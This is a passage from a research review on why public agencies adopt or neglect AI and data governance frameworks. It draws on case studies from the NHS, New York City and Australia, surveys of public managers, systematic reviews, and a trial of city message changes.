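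In principle, this avoids most of the problems the Dutch pilots ran into. The people who read the assessment can refuse the application. The team completes it before training a model on the scans, when changes are still easy. Applicants do most of the work and have a reason to do it, since they want approval, though committee members would still need time to read the assessments.

The platform was still "proposed" when the institute published its guide in February 2022. In slides for a meeting that October, the NHS AI Lab (2022) dated the trial from that spring and described it as covering "national medical imaging assets". The NHS Transformation Directorate gave the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database as an example of these assets. The lab had therefore found a second use for the assessment, with a database that already existed. But neither the NHS nor the institute appears to have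 published a completed assessment or the number of teams that tried one. There is also no public sign that the committee changed or refused a project because of an assessment.

None of the five usual explanations for low uptake fits this case well. The assessment suited the application process, and applicants would have had a strong reason to complete it. Commissioning for appearance is possible, since the lab got credit for a "first-of-its-kind" study whatever happened next, but moving the trial to another database suggests that officials wanted to use the tool. The simplest explanation is that the assessment was built for one project, which then stalled. A framework designed around a single platform fits it closely but may have no use without it. A commissioner could reduce this risk by naming a second, existing system in the contract.

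### New York's argument over what to count

New York City's council ordered advice on algorithms earlier than most governments did. Local Law 49 of 2018 required the mayor to set up an Automated Decision Systems Task Force, and Bill de Blasio appointed its members that May. The task force had to answer six questions, including how a person could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could test whether a system disadvantaged a protected group, and what agencies should publish. City agencies were the intended users, but the law let them withhold proprietary information and did not oblige them to follow the recommendations.

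The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had 17 members and three co-chairs from city agencies, universities and campaign groups, all serving unpaid alongside their normal jobs. They spent much of their time on the law's definition of an automated decision system, which covered any computerised algorithm that makes decisions or helps someone make them and, read literally, included a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Some members wanted to keep the broad definition because agencies could use a narrower one to leave systems out. Others thought a rule covering every spreadsheet would be impossible to carry out.

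After many months the members still had not agreed on an alternative, so they proposed ranking systems by priority. A system would rank higher if, for example, it used machine learning or personal information, or could seriously affect someone's liberty or finances. This was a sensible way around the dispute, but they left the ranking rules to a future city office.

They also disagreed about whether to look at real systems. At a public forum in April 2019, almost a year after their appointment, members confirmed that the city had still not given them a list of its systems, according to *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group. Some members thought they could not write good recommendations without examples, while others worried about privacy, security and suppliers' secrets. They eventually reviewed four systems, one each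 from the transport, police, education and fire departments. The two disputes probably made each other worse, because it was hard for the city to list its systems without a definition and for members to judge a definition without seeing which systems it would cover.

The final report, published in November 2019, contained only recommendations that everyone could accept. Members disagreed about whether the proposed central office should have enforcement powers, so the report did not recommend them. The NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group, complained that New Yorkers had learned little about how the city used these systems. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research institute that published a rival "shadow report", called the public record of the process insufficient. A city spokesperson told MuckRock, a news site, that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations"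 (MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*). Both sides may have been right, because it is much easier to agree that a city needs a central office than on what that office may forbid.

### Three mayors and two audits

De Blasio acted on part of the advice at once, with a 2019 executive order that created the post of "algorithms management and policy officer" and called for policies on ethical use. In the 25 months the order was in force, the city produced a system for reporting algorithms but no policies on using them fairly and no way to handle complaints, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The next mayor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in 2022 when he merged the city's technology bodies into one office.

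The state's chief auditor, Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, concluded in 2023 that the city had no effective AI governance framework. His staff examined four agencies and found that none had a formal policy for tracking what its AI tools were for or what they did. The police department pointed out that a federal standards body had evaluated its facial recognition software, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had read the evaluation or decided how accurate the software needed to be. The buildings department said it used no AI and did not consider itself responsible for AI used by the inspectors it approves to check building facades.

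Reporting was also incomplete. Agencies told the city about 23 tools in 2020, and the city published 16 of them. The city had told the probation department that it did not need to disclose its tools. The education department never reported a program that used AI to write personalised lesson plans.

The child welfare agency did better than the other three. It kept detailed records of its AI tools and took steps against bias in a model that selects which investigations get an extra review. It did this without a citywide framework, so the lack of one does not fully explain why the other agencies did worse.

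The city council made annual reporting a legal requirement in 2022. Eleven agencies reported 31 tools that year, and 19 agencies reported 86 for 2025, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The increase may reflect more use of AI, better reporting or both. Government Technology reported that the council still considered compliance inconsistent. But the legal duty to report has survived a change of mayor, while the officer's post did not. US federal inventories also became more durable after Congress wrote them into law.

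When DiNapoli's auditors returned in 2026, they found that the city had "partially implemented" all three of their 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had a steering committee, some guidance on generative AI and the beginnings of a risk assessment process, but still no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Officials still disagreed about what counted as AI, a question the task force had given up on seven years earlier. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that agencies chose whether to have their tools assessed and that the city relied on them to report what they used.

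In November 2025 the council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms, according to City & State (2025). The package creates an office to assess agencies' tools, enforce minimum standards and publish a directory of the systems it has reviewed, according to the New York City Council (2025). The office must also set up a process for public complaints. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall said the budget included six posts for the office, but by late August City Hall had announced nothing more.

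The record mostly supports the lack of an enforced duty as the explanation. Agencies could ignore the task force, and for years no official had the power to stop them. Limited capacity also mattered, since the members were unpaid and had no list. It is less clear whether the city wanted the task force mainly for appearance. The failure to provide a list could suggest so, but the city may not have had one.

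The new office resembles the one the task force recommended in 2019, but it also has enforcement powers. This could be what Carol Weiss called enlightenment, or council members could have reached the idea on their own after years of bad audits.

### Australia tests a form before requiring it

Australia's federal government tried out its draft framework before deciding whether to make it compulsory. A temporary taskforce with staff from 12 agencies wrote the draft in 2023 and 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) then recruited 21 agencies to test it from September to November 2024.

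According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, the draft had 11 sections. In the first three, an official describes the planned use of AI and rates its risks. If every risk is low, a senior manager can sign off and the assessment ends there. If any risk is medium or high, the official must complete the other eight sections, which cover topics including fairness, privacy and testing, and end with legal and internal reviews.

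Agencies reported 43 assessments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Twenty-two ended after the third section because the risks were low. Fourteen went further, but none of these got through the legal review or was finished before the pilot ended, and only a handful reached the agency's internal governance body. Agencies did not specify which kind of assessment they had done for the remaining seven.

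Legal review caused longer delays than filling in the form. In nearly 90% of survey responses, staff had completed the form within five working days, although one assessment involved more than 20 officials and took over 20 days. Legal teams usually needed at least several weeks, and they wanted to know exactly which legal questions to answer. Some agencies would have had to pay outside lawyers. Halving the number of questions on the form would have saved a day or two but would not have shortened the legal review.

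The DTA had extended the pilot from two months to three, but participants still found it too short. They also put more urgent work first because the pilot was optional. Ten of the 21 agencies assessed only one use of AI.

Sixteen agencies returned 23 surveys between them.

| Survey response | Share |
|---|---|
| Found the guidance helpful or very helpful | 87% |
| Identified risks that existing processes would have missed | 65% |
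| Rated the process four out of five for usefulness | 57% |
| Rated it five out of five | 0% |
| Changed the AI project as a result | 41% |

Of all the evidence in these cases, the last row comes closest to measuring uptake. The published percentages for that question fit 22 answers rather than 23, so about nine respondents reported a change. The DTA did not publish what the changes were, and someone who had only added a sentence to a user notice could have answered yes. Still, few evaluations of AI frameworks include this question, although adding it takes almost no effort.

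Participants had the most trouble with risk ratings. Officials using the draft had to rate each risk after allowing for their planned safeguards. An official who assumed the safeguards would work could rate the risk as low and skip the eight sections that would have examined those safeguards. Participants also said that officials "don't know what they don't know" about AI. The DTA thought some of the low ratings might be wrong.

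Some agencies added the assessment to their existing procedures without difficulty. Others, including large ones with their own risk teams, found that parts of it duplicated work they already did, but they also said it had uncovered risks their own procedures had missed.

Only two of the 43 uses were rated high-risk. The DTA rightly concluded that the pilot did not provide strong evidence for central oversight of high-risk AI. The pilot could hardly have done so, because agencies volunteered and chose their own cases, as they did in the FRAIA pilots, and most picked simple projects at an early stage.

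The DTA proposed making impact assessment compulsory while giving agencies some freedom to fit it into their own procedures. It also planned to have officials rate risks before taking safeguards into account, and to make the legal section clearer. By November 2025 it had renamed the framework an "impact assessment tool" to emphasise that it complements existing checks rather than replacing them (Digital Transformation Agency (2025)). In December 2025, the federal policy on responsible AI began requiring agencies to assess certain uses.

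This case supports two explanations for disuse, too little capacity and no enforced duty. It fits badly with the idea that the agency commissioned the work for appearance, because an agency that only wanted to look responsible would probably not have published that nobody finished a long assessment. The new duty should make managers give the work higher priority, but it does not shorten the wait for a lawyer, which gives officials one more reason to rate a risk as low.

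### Why shared data rules can fail even when everyone would gain

AI assessments usually concern one system and one team, while data governance often needs many departments to change their habits at once. A department that cleans up its records and stores them in a common format does all the work itself, but much of the benefit goes to other departments.

Economists call this a collective action problem. Benfeldt, Persson and Madsen (2020) applied the idea to Danish municipalities in *Data Governance as a Collective Action Problem*. The idea fits municipalities well because one municipality may run schools, roads and elderly care through departments with separate budgets and records.

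Suppose, with invented figures, that a municipality has five departments that each keep address records. Putting its records into a shared format takes a department 10 staff days a year. Each department that does so saves each of the five, including itself, three staff days a year.

| Departments taking part | Net days gained by one that takes part | Net days gained by one that does not |
|---|---|---|
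| 5 | 5 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five departments take part, each gains five days. But whatever the others do, a department is seven days better off staying out, because it avoids 10 days of work and loses only the three days its own clean records would have saved it. If every manager reasons this way, no department takes part or gains anything. This can happen even if no manager is lazy, ignorant or opposed to data governance, so training and awareness campaigns would not help.

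Changing the incentives would encourage departments to take part. The municipality could give each department at least seven days of extra staff time, or require participation and check the records. It could also limit the shared records to departments that contribute. A department that stayed out would then gain nothing, while each participant would gain two days if four departments took part (4 × 3 − 10 = 2) and more if others joined. With only three, each would lose a day (3 × 3 − 10 = −1). The municipality would have to recruit at least four departments together, because a scheme that started with one volunteer would probably collapse.

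Real departments are less predictable than the table suggests. Their managers work together for years and may return favours, which makes cooperation more likely. Nobody knows the savings in advance, and some departments gain enough from tidy records to do the work for their own benefit. The argument is most useful for diagnosis. If managers agree that shared data would be valuable and still do nothing, a commissioner should find out who would pay for the work before ordering another set of principles.

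AI assessments can have a milder version of the same problem. An assessment delays the team building a fraud model, while most of the benefit goes to claimants who will never know it spared them a false accusation.

### Thirteen barriers, unranked

Incentives are only one of the obstacles to good public data. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2010 to 2024 on data problems that hold back AI in government, screening 213 papers and analysing 43. They drafted a list of barriers from these papers, asked 21 experts, mostly academics with public sector experience, to criticise it, and ended up with 13 barriers.

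Five are technological, including a lack of suitable data, outdated computing equipment and records too incomplete or inconsistent for AI to use. Four are organisational, including unclear responsibilities and officials who know little about data. The other four come from an agency's surroundings and include cost, energy use, security and privacy concerns, and resistance to sharing data between organisations. The collective action problem is mainly a case of that resistance, though legal restrictions can also cause it.

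Nikiforova and colleagues also noted which outside pressures affect each barrier: laws and funding rules, professional norms, or a tendency to copy other organisations. This could help explain why a barrier persists even when a technical solution exists. For example, an agency may keep buying a rigid system because its neighbours bought the same one.

Like CFIR's list of determinants, this list is unranked, and a barrier may appear in many papers simply because it is easy to write about. Nikiforova and colleagues present the list as a diagnostic tool but acknowledge that it needs further testing before administrators can rely on it. They also warn that academic papers may overrepresent concepts and underrepresent what happened when governments used AI. For a commissioner, the list is probably most useful as a reminder that a department may need a better database before a new data rule can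 have any effect.

### A shared database that worked

Shared data arrangements did come into use with the Covid chest imaging database, where the NHS AI Lab took its assessment. During the pandemic, England's health service pooled chest scans so that researchers could develop AI for treating Covid patients, and people who wanted the scans applied through a common process. Officials considered the database successful enough to plan the much larger National Medical Imaging Platform on the same model.

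The collective action argument could explain why the smaller database might have been easier. Hospitals all faced the same disease and could expect to benefit soon from better tools, and the pandemic had brought in money for this work. A general platform would have needed scans of many conditions, for uses that nobody had yet specified, without an emergency to speed up the work. This explanation is plausible but untested. The officials who judged the database favourably also wanted to build something bigger, and a working database does not prove that any patient received better care.

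### Comparing the cases

These cases came to light because somebody had a reason to write about them. New York's task force was the first of its kind in the United States, so it attracted campaigners, reporters and auditors. The DTA needed evidence for its next draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute publishes its research whether or not anyone uses it, but an NHS body has little reason to announce that a trial lapsed. An agency may use a framework for years, or forget it, without leaving much trace.

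Published failures and successes are therefore not a random sample, so counting them cannot show how often frameworks fail or which features cause failure. For example, if most published failures had no budget for implementation, that would be weak evidence that the missing budget caused them, should most unreported successes have had none either.

The last row of the table describes the invented municipality, because it illustrates an argument and not a particular Danish authority.

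| Case | Owner | Budget | Duty | Fit with existing process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS imaging assessment | NHS AI Lab, with a planned access committee | No published budget for running it | Condition of getting the data | Close, but tied to one planned platform | Trial announced, no published results |
| New York task force | City officials, then an officer whose post the next mayor abolished | Unpaid members, supported by city staff | None to follow the advice; annual reporting by law since 2022 | Hard to judge, since members saw only four systems | General advice; central office overdue in August 2026 |
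| Australian pilot | DTA | Agencies' own staff | None during the pilot; compulsory for certain uses since December 2025 | Good in some agencies, duplication in others | 22 short assessments finished, no long ones; about nine reports of changed projects |
| Covid imaging database | National NHS bodies | Pandemic investment | Users had to apply for access | Met an immediate need | Working database and a plan to extend it |
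| Shared municipal records | Each department, for its own records | Each department pays for its own work | None | Competes with departments' own formats | Nobody takes part unless the incentives change |

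## Surveys and reviews of what predicts uptake

Surveys can cover agencies where nothing notable happened, which published case reports can miss. But most surveys of AI in government measure whether agencies use AI, not whether they use AI governance frameworks, and an agency that uses more AI can use its framework less. Suppose one agency launches six AI systems without assessing any of them, while another uses its framework to assess three, drops two because of what it finds, and launches one. A survey of AI adoption would rank the first agency higher.

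Some surveys measure outcomes even further from uptake. *Organizational Readiness and Employees' Intention to Adopt Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2026), a Greek study, examines whether municipal employees intend to adopt AI. *Examining how AI capabilities can foster organizational performance in public organizations* (2023) surveys 168 municipalities in Norway, Germany and Finland to test whether being good at AI improves an organisation's performance. A factor that predicts intentions or performance may not predict whether anyone completes an impact assessment.

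### Officials who use university research

A 2003 Canadian study in *Public Administration Review* is closer to the problem of commissioned advice, although it predates AI frameworks. Réjean Landry, Moktar Lamari and Nabil Amara surveyed 833 government officials and scored each official's use of university research on a scale from receiving it to letting it influence a decision. Good predictors of use included the effort officials put into acquiring research, their links with researchers, and the organisation they worked in. The characteristics of the research itself did not explain use.

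If the same holds for AI frameworks, a ministry would gain more from keeping a framework's authors in contact with project teams than from paying for a better framework. But officials who already value research may both seek out researchers and use their work. If so, arranging more meetings for other officials would achieve less than the survey suggests.

Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, also analysed answers from 833 officials. They found that officials used research to make decisions, understand problems and justify positions, and that all three uses played a significant role at once. A single score for "use" can therefore hide the difference between an official who used research to change a policy and one who cited it to justify a position. It is unclear how far the results apply to project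 teams, who rarely choose the frameworks they receive.

### Fourteen possible influences in seven EU countries

Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi (2024), in *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?*, surveyed 576 managers in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A commercial survey company recruited them in March 2024. The managers used a seven-point scale to rate how extensively their organisation had adopted AI in services, internal operations and policy decisions. They also answered questions about 14 possible influences on adoption.

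The researchers used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome when the other factors are held constant. These are some of the results from their fullest model:

| Factor | Standardised coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits of AI | 0.22 | Yes |
| Clear AI strategy | 0.18 | Yes |
| In-house expertise | 0.13 | Yes |
| Perceived demand from citizens | 0.13 | Yes |
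| Leadership support | 0.12 | Yes |
| Culture open to innovation | 0.10 | Yes |
| National government support | 0.04 | No |
| Budget | −0.02 | No |

A coefficient of 0.12 means that managers who rated leadership one standard deviation higher rated adoption 0.12 standard deviations higher, other things being equal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the middle of the sample and about the 55th percentile. Each factor is weak on its own, but a manager one standard deviation higher on all six significant factors would be at about the 81st percentile. The model accounts for 49% of the variation in reported adoption.

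The order of the six predictors is uncertain. Leadership's significance level implies that its effect could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to a little over 0.2, so leadership could matter hardly at all or almost as much as expected benefits.

Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi list good data and a positive attitude towards AI among the factors with no significant relation to adoption, but their regression table gives both a small, statistically significant negative coefficient (−0.09 and −0.10). Good data and enthusiasm presumably do not reduce adoption. The negative signs are more likely a side effect of strong correlations among the ratings, which could also distort the small positive coefficients.

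The leadership score probably includes some of the effect of funding, because one leadership question was whether leaders made enough money available for AI. The budget result therefore does not show that money is unimportant.

National government support is the factor most relevant to commissioned frameworks. Managers were asked whether the government provided a robust ethical framework and clear policies on AI use and data security. The coefficient for this factor was 0.25 before the researchers added technological and organisational factors, and 0.04 afterwards. Perhaps managers who think well of their own organisation also think well of national policy, and the first figure reflected little else. But a national framework might also help an agency write its own strategy and build expertise, in which case holding those factors constant would hide some of the framework's effect. Either way,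 the survey covered whether managers thought a good framework existed, not whether anyone in their organisation used it.

Organisation size made little difference to AI adoption. Among managers who knew how many AI projects their organisation had, 59% of those in organisations with 21 to 100 staff reported at least one in use, compared with 62% in organisations with more than 2,000. In the US, large agencies were far more likely than small ones to have published the required AI inventory. Small agencies may acquire AI about as readily as large ones but document it less, though these findings come from different countries and years.

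### Why leadership came first in Sweden

Kadarla, Jonathan and Perjons (2025), in *From Readiness to Public Value*, found that leadership support was the strongest enabler of AI adoption in Swedish municipalities. In February and March 2025, they surveyed officials responsible for AI or digital work in 30 of the country's 290 municipalities. They started with people who had direct experience of AI and asked them to suggest others. Their regression tested three predictors, and only leadership support (p = 0.043) was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Public trust (p = 0.477) and budget (p = 0.422) were not.

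Leadership ranked first of three predictors in the Swedish model, but fifth of the six significant factors in the seven-country survey. The Swedish model did not include strategy, expertise or expected benefits, all of which may be correlated with good leadership. Its result could also be due to chance, because even if none of three independent predictors had any effect, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about 14% of the time.

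With so few municipalities, the lack of a significant result for trust or budget is weak evidence that neither matters. In a sample of 30, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so many effects large enough to matter would go undetected. Officials did describe money as an obstacle in their written answers. One in Huddinge, near Stockholm, wrote that municipalities often prioritize immediate administrative needs over AI projects.

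Leadership support correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the priority municipalities gave AI projects. If we treat the sample as random, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Kadarla and colleagues later describe the same figure as a correlation with an innovation-oriented culture, so it is unclear which they measured. If they measured priority, the result is hardly surprising, because setting priorities is much of what leaders do.

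The officials' comments are stronger evidence for the finding than the regression is. One said that without clear direction "projects stall despite technical readiness". Similarly, in the weight-management programme for American veterans, committed leaders found ways around shortages. But a leader who pushes AI projects forward may also regard an ethics review as a delay. The survey suggests that leadership is a likely cause of AI adoption, but it contains no direct evidence that leadership leads agencies to use frameworks.

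### Pressure from above and from citizens

Mikalef, Lemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling AI capabilities in government agencies*, reached almost opposite conclusions about outside influences. They surveyed senior technology managers in 91 municipalities in Germany, Norway and Finland. The outcome was AI capability, an organisation's ability to assemble and use the resources AI requires. Government pressure, government incentives and regulatory support were all associated with capability, as were perceived costs and an innovative organisation. Pressure from citizens and the perceived value of AI were not important.

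In the seven-country survey, citizens' demands and expected benefits mattered, but national government support did not. The two surveys may differ partly because they measured different outcomes, since a municipality can build up skills before it launches anything. They also asked different questions. A subsidy or a deadline changes what a manager has to do, while an ethical framework may only describe what a manager ought to do. If this explains the difference, governments should not expect a published framework to have the same effect as money or pressure. But the surveys covered different people in different years, and neither was designed to test this explanation.

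Openness to innovation is the only influence that clearly works in the same direction in both surveys. Even its effect on the uptake of governance frameworks is ambiguous, because an organisation that rewards risk-taking may be quick to try a new assessment or quick to launch a system without one.

### What small governments say they need

*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports a Pennsylvania survey that did ask about governance. The 35 respondents were mostly senior staff in townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, and more than a quarter used free personal accounts for work tasks. Most had no policy on generative AI, although more than half of those without one thought one would be valuable.

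Half of the respondents named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible adoption, and 38% named the budget, a difference of about four people in this small sample. Respondents most wanted to see how similar governments nearby used AI and to receive basic training. They ranked live learning from their peers well above a formal report or written guidance. Silva and colleagues conclude that local governments "do not want another framework".

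That conclusion goes slightly too far, because respondents also wanted help writing a policy, and a short template would probably suit many of them. Respondents chose to take part, and one of the organisations behind the survey, the Local Government Academy, educates local officials, so people who already value its courses may have been more likely to answer. Still, their preference for contact over documents fits the Canadian finding about links between researchers and officials.

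About two-fifths of respondents, the largest group, described their leaders' position on AI as neutral or unclear. Silva and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why so few had policies. They could have tested this by comparing governments with and without supportive leaders, though 35 answers would have been too few to show much. Making the same comparison across several hundred governments would provide much better evidence on governance than another study of AI adoption.

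### Why similar measures produced different results

Researchers have studied governance more directly in case studies. Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, reviewed 21 studies of how public bodies tried to make their use of AI responsible. They selected the studies from 1,301 documents, 89 of which they read in full, and identified 75 measures, including audits, training, ethics boards and public workshops. For each measure, they looked at the setting in which an organisation introduced it, how people responded, and what followed. This method, called realist synthesis, is meant to explain why a measure works in one place and fails in another.

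Three of the studies covered audits. In the Spanish and Dutch studies, where regulation was stronger and organisations had more capacity, audits led people to anticipate problems, and accountability and fairness improved. In the Finnish study, where organisations were fragmented, audits made things more visible to outsiders but did not make anyone accountable.

Three other studies, from Denmark, Britain and the Netherlands, covered impact assessments. They found that transparency and privacy improved while teams were designing their systems, but that these gains eroded once the systems were in use, as organisations put documentation ahead of action. An evaluation that ended when the team submitted its assessment would have shown only the gains.

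Gagua and colleagues identify three patterns. The most useful for commissioners is that measures worked when organisations built them into roles and routines with some follow-up. Clear regulation helped but was not enough alone. An ethics board for AuroraAI, a Finnish public service programme, brought several professions together and supported the use of anonymised data, but its late start limited its influence. Other boards lacked the power to act on their advice.

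The second pattern is that developers often controlled what an audit or assessment covered, which left people who knew the service with little say. Inviting more participants did not always help, because those most confident about technology tended to dominate. The third is that showing people how a system works builds justified trust only if they can understand and challenge what they see. Otherwise, it may only make them rely on the system more. Some training also made staff more willing to accept the system's output.

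The evidence for each of these explanations is thin. The conclusion about audits and impact assessments rests on six studies. The original researchers seldom explained why people responded as they did, so Gagua and colleagues often had to infer the reason, and they present their explanations as plausible rather than proven. The reasoning may also be circular, because if reviewers call a practice "embedded" when staff kept using it, then embedded practices last almost by definition. A stricter test would record beforehand whether, for example, a project needed a signed assessment to get its budget, and check a year later what the assessments had changed.

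The review also overlaps with the fieldwork on officials' daily work, because it includes Veale, Van Kleek and Binns's interviews with public sector modellers. Agreement between the two is therefore not fully independent evidence.

### Counting what researchers mention

Peters (2026), in *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, selected 24 studies from 682 records to find out which structures help or hinder responsible AI. Eight of the 24 named no concrete governance mechanism. Standards appeared in eight studies, ethics boards in four, impact assessments in two and audits in two.

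| Barrier | Studies | Enabler | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural resistance | 18 | Institutional support | 17 |
| Lack of technical and ethical skills | 17 | Strategic alignment | 15 |
| Legal constraints | 14 | Dedicated funding | 15 |
| Poor data quality | 11 | | |

These figures count how many studies mentioned each factor, not how much difference it made. Fifteen studies identified funding as an enabler, but budget had almost no separate association with adoption in the seven-country survey. Several of the 24 studies are literature reviews, so the same original finding can be counted more than once.

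Peters concludes that much of the governance is symbolic, with boards and standards that have no means of enforcement. This may well be true, but the eight studies without a named mechanism are weak evidence for it. Many of the 24 studies are about AI adoption in general, and one is about public trust in different applications. Such studies may not mention ethics boards because they were about something else. Peters also acknowledges that the review did not test how deeply governments had implemented the mechanisms.

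Only 10 of the 24 studies in the review assessed an outcome; nine described partial success and one described failure. One failure is too few to show what distinguishes failures from successes. The review's figures on evaluation also conflict, since 18 studies cannot have used ethical alignment as a criterion if more than half of the 24 reported no criteria.

The two reviews have no study in common, although they cover nearly the same subject and searched about a year apart. Gagua and colleagues required evidence from real organisations, while Peters also accepted conceptual papers and reviews. Both conclude that formal measures often become symbolic, and their agreement is somewhat reassuring because they drew on different studies. But both interpret their results with Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, which may have made symbolic compliance easier to see.

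### How much weight the evidence can bear

Nearly all the survey results depend on one person describing both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Suppose leadership has no influence on adoption, but cheerful managers rate everything a little higher. If cheerfulness correlates at 0.35 with the ratings of both leadership and adoption, those two ratings will correlate at about 0.12 (0.35 × 0.35), the same size as leadership's coefficient in the seven-country survey. Regression removes some of this correlation because the other ratings reflect the same cheerfulness, but it probably doesn't remove all of it. Managers may also not know the answer. In the seven-country survey, 15% could not say how many AI projects their organisation had in use.

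Each of the surveys of AI adoption also questioned people only once, so reverse causation is possible. An agency that already has several AI projects has more reason to write a strategy and hire experts.

The evidence also comes disproportionately from northern Europe. Nine of the 21 studies that Gagua and colleagues reviewed involve Nordic countries, and two of the three countries that Mikalef and colleagues surveyed are Nordic. Several of the more encouraging results, such as public workshops that shaped a service, came from places where people already trusted the government. Residents elsewhere could attend the same workshop and assume that officials have already made the decision.

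The table labels each result by the outcome that researchers measured.

| Factor | Direction | Strength of the evidence | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership support | Positive | Coefficient of 0.12 among 576 managers; p = 0.043 in 30 municipalities | Reported AI adoption |
| Clear AI strategy | Positive | Coefficient of 0.18 in one survey | Reported AI adoption |
| In-house expertise | Positive | Coefficient of 0.13 in one survey | Reported AI adoption |
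| Lack of expertise | Negative | Named by half of a 35-person sample | Opinion about barriers to responsible adoption |
| Innovative culture | Positive | Coefficient of 0.10; also associated in 91 municipalities | Reported AI adoption; AI capability |
| Expected benefits | Mixed | Coefficient of 0.22 in one survey, unimportant in another | Reported AI adoption; AI capability |
| Demand from citizens | Mixed | Coefficient of 0.13 in one survey, unimportant in another | Reported AI adoption; AI capability |
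| Budget | Unclear | No separate association in two surveys, but officials call it a barrier | Reported AI adoption |
| National frameworks and policies | Unclear | Coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.04 when other factors are added | Reported AI adoption |
| Government pressure and incentives | Positive | Associated in 91 municipalities | AI capability |
| Links with researchers | Positive | Good predictor among 833 officials | Use of university research |
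| Follow-up built into routines, with enforcement | Positive | Six case studies, interpreted by reviewers | Real or symbolic compliance |

Only the last row comes close to uptake, and it has no measured effect size. The larger samples mostly measured something else.

A better survey would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask each agency whether anyone assessed the last AI system it launched, when they did so, and what the team changed as a result. They could also request the assessment and compare its date with the launch date. Someone other than the person who completed the assessment could rate leadership, staffing and workload, preferably a year earlier. Australia's pilot showed that officials will answer the question about changes, and adding the dates would help separate uptake from forms that teams completed after the launch.

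## Experiments on what governments adopt

Even a well-designed survey can't rule out that agencies with supportive leaders differ from the rest in other ways. Random assignment largely avoids this problem by making the groups similar on average, but no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned public agencies to different ways of getting them to use an AI or data governance framework. Gagua and colleagues note that most research on responsible AI in government relies on one or a few cases. The closest experiments tested letters to residents and taxpayers.

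A few experiments are closer to AI but don't test what governments adopt. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, randomly varied the incentives, training data, reminders and technical advice that about 400 AI engineers received, then checked their algorithms for bias. Most of the bias came from the training data. The experiment was on individual engineers, so it could not test whether an agency would keep up a new practice. Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?*, tested how introducing an algorithmic decision tool affected staff at a Danish unemployment insurance fund. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) uses language models to simulate staff at different levels of an organisation applying the NIST risk framework. This may reveal instructions that are hard to apply, but it leaves out the backlog of cases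 that real caseworkers face.

### What 30 American cities kept

The Behavioural Insights Team applies behavioural science to public services. From 2015 to 2019, its North American office helped cities test small changes to letters, emails and other messages, such as simplifying a letter about unpaid traffic fines. The cities randomly assigned people to different versions of each message. On average, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

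For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos asked the 67 departments in 30 cities that had run 73 of these trials which changes they had kept. Getting an answer for every trial took a year and about four exchanges per department. They counted a change as adopted if the department had used it in its messages at any time after the trial. This measure is closer to uptake than to a formal decision, because residents received the new version.

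Conditions were unusually favourable because city staff had helped design the changes, lawyers and communications teams had approved them, and each city had results from its own residents. Cities still kept only 20 of the 73 changes (27%). The researchers had also asked 118 people, mostly academics, to predict the results. Some of the forecasts in the table come from a shorter summary by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024).

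| Trials | Changes kept | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 27% | 32% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% | 13% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% | 49% |
| Altered an existing message | 67% (14 of 21) | 41% |
| Created a new message | 12% (6 of 52) | 30% |

The forecasters were nearly right about the overall share of changes that cities kept, but they expected evidence to matter more than it did. Cities kept 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had no benefit or did harm. They were somewhat more likely to keep changes with larger effects, but that difference could be due to chance.

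A city's characteristics did little to predict whether it kept a change. Larger cities kept 32% of changes and smaller ones 22%. Cities kept 33% when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% when nobody was. The second difference is consistent with the concern that frameworks lapse when their supporters leave, but with 73 trials it is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

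Whether the message already existed mattered far more. Cities dropped nearly all the new messages, including two that had raised response rates by more than 20 percentage points. As a result, cities gained only about a third of the improvement they would have gained by keeping every change that worked.

### How the researchers separated inertia from cost

The cost of materials is probably not the main reason for the gap. An existing letter already has a budget for printing and postage, while a new one needs money every year. If that explained the gap, it would be smaller for emails and text messages, which cost almost nothing to send, but it was nearly identical for paper and electronic messages.

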